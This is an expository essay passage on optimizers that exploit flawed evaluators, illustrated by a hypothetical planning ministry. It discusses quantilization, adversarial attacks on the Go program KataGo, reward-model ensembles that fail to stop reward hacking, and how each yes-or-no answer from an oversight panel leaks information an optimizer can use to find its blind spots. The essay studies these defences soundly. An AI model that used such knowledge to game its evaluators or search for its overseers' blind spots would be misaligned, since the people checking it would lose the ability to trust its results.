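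Taylor suggests keeping more of the benefit by restricting only some effects, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization. The ministry might require a plan's effects on the brain to be ordinary while letting the software search freely for unusual jobs, homes and timetables. People could then live in many unfamiliar ways, and sedation would still be rare. But the ministry has to know beforehand which effects to restrict, and restricting effects on the brain would not stop the software from choosing a harmful timetable.

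It could also widen the search in stages, using each quantilizer's output distribution as the next one's reference. Without checks between stages, two rounds at q = 2^−10 are enough to raise an exploit's probability from 2^−20 to 1.

### Rivals that search without limits

One of Turner's correspondents raised a different problem. If one developer builds an AI that doesn't maximize and another builds one that does, the first AI will lose in a fair competition, such as an economic one where both start with equal abilities and resources. Developers who restricted their systems would then lose influence to developers who didn't.

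Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that considers every possible plan wastes effort defending its judgement against the most misleading ones, while an agent that avoids those parts of the search can spend its resources on plans that work. The ministry's example supports him when both sides rely on the same flawed evaluator. With one flawed draft in 10,000, a ministry that stops at 300 drafts gets an average true value of about 1.8, while a rival that goes on to 10,000 gets a higher score but an average true value of −2.2.

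This answer is weaker when the score accurately measures what decides the contest. Two companies can both count their sales correctly, and the one that searches harder for ways to sell may well win, even if its methods harm customers. Its evaluator then measures sales correctly and misses only the harm to people the company doesn't have to please. The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't help the more careful company stay in business.

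An agreement or law that limited everyone's search would remove the disadvantage if each side could verify the other's compliance. Taylor has asked whether an organization could instead use a restricted agent to stop dangerous rival projects, and what abilities the agent would need. *When to use quantilization* leaves open whether quantilizers can handle any task of that importance, and calls for experiments to find out.

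## Finding flaws, repairing them and checking with a second judge

Penalties and restrictions leave the evaluator's flaws in place. The ministry could instead find and repair the flaws until the classifier correctly judges every life the planning software can propose. Whether this can work depends mostly on how many flaws there are and how much repairing one helps to fix others.

### A race to find the same bug

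In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson calculated the odds in a race of this kind. He imagined a large program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with enormous resources finds 100,000 in the same year, but has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug.

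One of Anderson's printed figures is off by a factor of ten. He gives the defender 10 million hours of testing a year, which would find only 10,000 bugs and give a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. Finding 100,000 bugs would take roughly 100 million hours.

Even at 100 million hours a year, testing for more years doesn't help the defender much. After ten years the attacker has found about ten bugs. If both sides test at random, there is a 63% chance that the defender has found any particular one of them, and about a 1% chance that it has found all ten. If the attacker instead waits until the defender has repaired everything it found in those ten years, more than a third of the original bugs remain, so the attacker needs about 2,700 hours to find one, compared with 1,000 at the start.

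This result requires bugs that are very numerous, unrelated and equally hard to find. Anderson discusses some ways the defender might escape it. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs a hundred helpers, which is still far less effort than the defender makes. The defender gains more when bugs share a cause. For example, if half of the critical bugs are of one type, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine-runnable form) might remove that half at once.

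The defender can also win if the critical part of the system is small enough to contain few bugs. If there were ten bugs instead of a million, each as hard to find as before, the attacker would need 100 million hours on average to find the first. At 1,000 hours a year, that is 100,000 years. The defender would still find only about one of the ten each year, but this would hardly matter because the attacker would be so unlikely to find any.

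The defender also benefits when some bugs are easier to find than others. Suppose a system had 1,000 easy bugs in addition to Anderson's million, and each easy bug turned up once in a million hours. Half of the attacker's discoveries would then be easy bugs. The defender would find practically all of the easy bugs within a year, so the chance that the defender already has the attacker's bug would rise from 10% to about 55%.

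The ministry's task is harder than that of Anderson's defender in one way and probably easier in another. Its opponent is planning software that can score a thousand lives a second, rather than a part-time tester, and the panels need half an hour to judge one life. But many of the classifier's mistakes probably share a cause, such as its trust in survey answers. If correcting one of them corrected the rest, the engineers would need far fewer than a million repairs.

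### Repairing a superhuman Go program

Researchers have used the board game Go to test whether repairs carry over in this way. Go gives a defender good conditions, because programs play it far better than people do, the rules limit what an opponent can try, and it is always clear who won. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, has a neural network that estimates who is winning and a search that uses those estimates to look ahead. The network is an evaluator, and an opponent can beat the program by steering the game into positions that the network misjudges.

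In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit flaws in the Go program KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query the copy's network but could not see the numbers inside it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the opponent won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched at a superhuman level, with 4,096 "visits" (roughly, positions examined) per move. At 10 million visits, it still won 72%. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent is bad at ordinary Go, and amateurs can beat it.

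Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

1. *Practice on known positions.* From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from hand-written positions of the kind it misjudged. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
2. *Repeated rounds of attack and repair.* The researchers trained an opponent against the program, then trained the program against that opponent, and went through nine such rounds. In each repair phase, 18% of the program's games were against the latest opponent and the rest were against itself.
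3. *A different network.* KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, might be the cause. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

They then trained fresh opponents against each finished program.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Fresh opponent's win rate |
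|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, opponent trained throughout | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Both kinds of adversarial training protected the program against attacks it had practised on. After practice on known positions, KataGo never lost to the 2022 opponent. The researchers then trained that opponent further, using 8% as much computation as the defence had used, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. In the nine-round experiment, each repaired program quickly learned to beat the previous opponent in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but the next opponent then found a different attack.

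In most cases the "something else" was a variation on the original attack. People who understand one version can easily handle the others, but the network did not generalise like this. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these results, KataGo's developer listed about ten ways in which positions in this family can differ. Ten differences with only two possible values each would give 1,024 kinds of position. These positions almost never come up when the program plays itself, so it has little data on any of them. An opponent in training stops searching once it finds one winning flaw, so the defender repairs one or two kinds per round.

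So one repair did not fix all the flaws, even though they shared a cause. Similarly, engineers who correct the classifier's score for life D might find that it still overrates people who are on a different sedative or give different cheerful answers.

The nine rounds of repairs did make flaws much harder to find and exploit, at least for an opponent that had not taken part in them. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained opponent won only 4% of its games against the repaired program, and more training stopped helping it. The original KataGo lost 97% of its games to the 2022 opponent at the same number of visits. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

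Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. When they mixed transformer and convolutional layers in one network, the attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games from the original attack and didn't train a new opponent against their network. KataGo's training on known positions had looked perfect on that kind of test. All these figures describe programs from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how easily someone could beat a current one.

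It is unclear how much Go opponents have in common with optimizers. John_Maxwell (2019), in the LessWrong post *The Goodhart Game*, points out that an adversary selects an input because the model gets it wrong, whereas an optimizer selects an input because it scores well. The ministry's software isn't searching for the classifier's mistakes as such, so when flaws are rare and good plans score highly, it may never run into one. The difference matters much less once the software can reach an exploit, because a search for high scores then leads to the exploit just as a search for mistakes would.

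### Panels of evaluators

Instead of repairing one classifier, the ministry could train several and hope that a life which fools one doesn't fool the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes two pessimistic rules for combining their scores. One uses the lowest score in the group. The other takes the average and subtracts a penalty that grows with the members' disagreement. Coste and colleagues found that groups scored this way reduce overoptimization.

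Developers usually pretrain a reward model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on human preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models whose pretraining started from different random numbers worked better than groups whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and that both beat a single model. Neither kind of group eliminated reward hacking. Some exploits succeeded against every member because all of them made the same kind of error.

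A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose J judges each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error in their average score then has variance

v = σ² × (1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ).

As J grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρ. No number of judges brings the variance below ρσ². Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this formula to search. If an optimizer picks the best-scored of K options, and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the judges overrate the winner by at most

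√(2v ln K)

on average, apart from any constant error that affects all the options equally.

Suppose one classifier's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the software chooses among 1,000 plans, so the limit is 37 points. Four classifiers with unrelated errors would lower it to 19. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, four classifiers would lower it only to 29, and an unlimited number only to 26. If the ministry then searched a million plans, the limit would return to 37 even with an unlimited number of these correlated classifiers.

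Real groups of judges are often closer to the correlated case. In one comparison by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models were equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. They also cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine language models serving as judges amounted to about two effective votes. A correlation of about 0.44 is enough to produce Kohli's result under the formula above.

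The ministry can't discover shared errors by comparing its classifiers with one another. If all four give life D a score of 97, either D is a wonderful life or all four are wrong in the same way, and the scores would be the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that adding any amount to an option's true value and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error changes no score. Disagreement between judges therefore reveals only the errors they don't share.

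Disagreement still helps find those. In John_Maxwell's example, one model is right 99% of the time and a second, with unrelated errors, is right 99.9% of the time. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, the first is wrong about ten times out of eleven. So if the ministry's engineers searched for disagreements, most of what they found would be real flaws, but they would miss life D if both classifiers relied on the surveys.

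To test how much groups of judges help, Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and used five judges to choose among them. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the 120 held-out problems. The judge that had looked best beforehand picked a correct answer for 7.5% of these problems, and averaging all five judges' scores did so for 10%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was reliably better than the average. Groups of five also overrated their chosen answers less than single judges did. But the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so small differences depend on very few correct answers.

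Measuring the shared error takes a lot of evidence from outside the group. Afrin and Shihab devised a test that compares the judges with two independent standards and gives a guaranteed limit on how much the judges overrate a winner. With data from 80 problems, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs of answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also concludes that groups of reward models can't eliminate reward hacking without additional information about answers unlike those in the training data.

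### Judging only the winner

So far, the ministry has been trying to get the evaluator right about every plan in reach. A second judge has a much easier job if it only has to assess the plan the software has chosen. A panel, for example, can spend a week on that plan, interviewing doctors and visiting volunteers. It can know nothing about nearly all of the 10^365 possible year-long plans and still judge this one correctly.

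In the earlier example, one draft in 10,000 is flawed and outscores every sound plan. Suppose a panel wrongly approves 1% of flawed plans, never rejects a sound one, and makes mistakes unrelated to the classifier's. The ministry can show the panel only the top-scoring plan and drop it if the panel rejects it. Or the software can search for the highest-scoring draft that the panel would approve. The table shows how often the ministry carries out a flawed plan under each approach.

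| Plans drafted | No panel | Panel judges the winner once | Panel's verdict guides the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 1% | 63% |

If the panel judges only the winner, the risk never exceeds 1%, however long the software searches. The software selects for high scores, and a high score doesn't predict whether the panel will make a mistake. If the panel's verdict guides the search, the software picks a flawed draft whenever it finds one that the panel would wrongly approve. One draft in a million is like this, so a search through a million drafts will probably find one.

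The single check prevents harm but doesn't supply a good plan. With a million drafts, the winner is nearly always flawed, so the ministry ends up with no plan 99% of the time. The ministry does better when it combines the panel with a short search. With 300 drafts, 97% of winners are sound, and the chance of carrying out a flawed plan is about 0.03%.

There is some evidence of this protection from real experiments. When Eisenstein and colleagues optimized a language model against one reward model, its score from a second reward model often did not improve. The second model could therefore reveal false gains, even though it was trained on the same data and differed from the first only in its random starting point.

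In Go, the 2022 opponent won 97% of games against the network it had trained against, but only 2.5% against the vision transformer, which it had never played, when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78%, although the transformer was by then using 65,536 visits and was much harder to beat. Even the 2.5% win rate before that training is high for an opponent that loses to amateurs, so the two networks evidently shared part of the weakness despite their different designs.

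The main limit on this defence is that the judges may share weaknesses. A panel that reads only the classifier's records would approve life D almost every time, so asking it only once would not help.

### What the optimizer learns from each answer

Many cases fall between a single check and a check that guides the whole search. The ministry might let its engineers submit a revised plan after a rejection, or ask the panel about a few drafts. The number of bits the panel's answers reveal limits the damage.

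Suppose the panel has a probability of at most β of wrongly approving any given bad plan chosen without any knowledge of the panel. The probability comes from whatever is random about the panel, such as who sits on it. Now suppose the optimizer asks k yes-or-no questions before making its final proposal.

1. Settle any random choices the optimizer makes. Its final proposal then depends only on the answers it receives.
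2. There are at most 2^k possible sequences of k answers, and so at most 2^k possible final proposals.
3. For each of these proposals, the chance that it is bad and the panel approves it is at most β.
4. The chance that this is true of any of them is therefore at most 2^k × β.

If β is one in a million, ten answers leave a risk of at most 0.1%, but twenty raise the limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The factor 2^k is a worst case that applies when each answer halves the number of places where the panel's blind spot could be. If the ministry instead submits one plan after another until the panel approves one, the answers are always a run of noes followed by a yes, so the risk after k submissions is at most k × β.

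*The Reusable Holdout* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, applies this sort of counting to a problem in statistics. Researchers often keep some data aside as a *holdout* to test a finished model. If they keep testing and adjusting the model, they gradually fit it to the holdout, and the test results stop meaning much. Dwork and colleagues put a program between the researcher and the holdout. The program compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the holdout. When the two roughly agree, it reports only the training result, so the researcher learns almost nothing about the holdout. When they differ, it reports the holdout result with random noise added. This lets researchers reuse a holdout many more times than they otherwise could.

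Daniel Russo and James Zou, in *Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory* (2016), give a limit for averages instead of rare failures. Suppose a test's errors have a standard deviation of σ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the choice of what to test depends on those errors through at most I nats of information, the test overrates the chosen item by at most

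σ√(2I)

on average. This is the formula that limited the gain from K nats of optimization, σ√(2K), and the proof is essentially the same. Here the thing that selection can inflate is the test's error.

The ministry's engineers need this result for their own repairs. Suppose they set aside 10,000 rated lives to measure how often each new version of the classifier correctly tells good lives from bad ones. The standard deviation of that measurement is at most half a percentage point. One bit of feedback can inflate the measured accuracy by about 0.6 points on average, and 100 bits by about 6. After 100 yes-or-no decisions about which version to keep, an apparent improvement of five points might not be real.

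Developers may give an optimizer information without thinking of it as feedback. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes between tools that supply a training signal and tools that only evaluate the result, and subjectively rates the second kind as less likely to be exploited. It adds that an evaluation tool still exerts some optimization pressure if developers use it to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings. Training 20 models and releasing one that passes multiplies the risk of exploitation by up to 20. More detailed feedback can also reveal more information each time, since a score from 0 to 100 can reveal 6.7 bits, while a panel's yes-or-no answer reveals at most one.

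Published tests leak too, since an optimizer can learn about them without asking anything. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), model an evaluator who wants AI developers to improve on all the tasks that matter to society and can test only some of them. If the tasks are public, developers concentrate on those. If the evaluator draws them at random from a private collection, developers have a reason to improve across the board. But every round of testing reveals some tasks. In one version of the model, the developer starts with an accurate idea of which tasks matter, and the loss to society after m revealed tasks is at most

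4B × m/(m + N),

where N is the number of tasks that exist and B is the largest difference that a choice of model can make on any task. With 1,000 tasks and 20 revealed per round, the limit is 36% of B after five rounds. After 17 rounds it exceeds B, which the loss can never do anyway, so the guarantee has run out. Revealing one task per round would make it last for more than 300 rounds, but a score based on a single task is very noisy. Truong and colleagues find that evaluators can recover the lost protection by continually adding tasks they had previously missed.

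Training against a check is the extreme case. If reinforcement learning runs for 1,000 steps and the panel judges 100 plans at each step, the optimizer receives up to 100,000 bits, and the factor 2^100,000 makes any guarantee meaningless. The optimizer might still miss the panel's blind spots, because the limit covers the worst case and real training doesn't use every bit. But the mathematics no longer rules out finding them, and the panel has become part of the evaluator.

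The same thing happens, more slowly, when the ministry uses the panel to repair the classifier. Each plan the panel rejects exposes a flaw in the classifier, so the engineers have good reason to add the plan to the training data. The classifier then learns what this panel objects to, and the panel increasingly sees plans that it has trouble faulting. To find out whether the repairs have worked, the ministry needs a second panel that played no part in them, preferably with evidence the first panel never saw.
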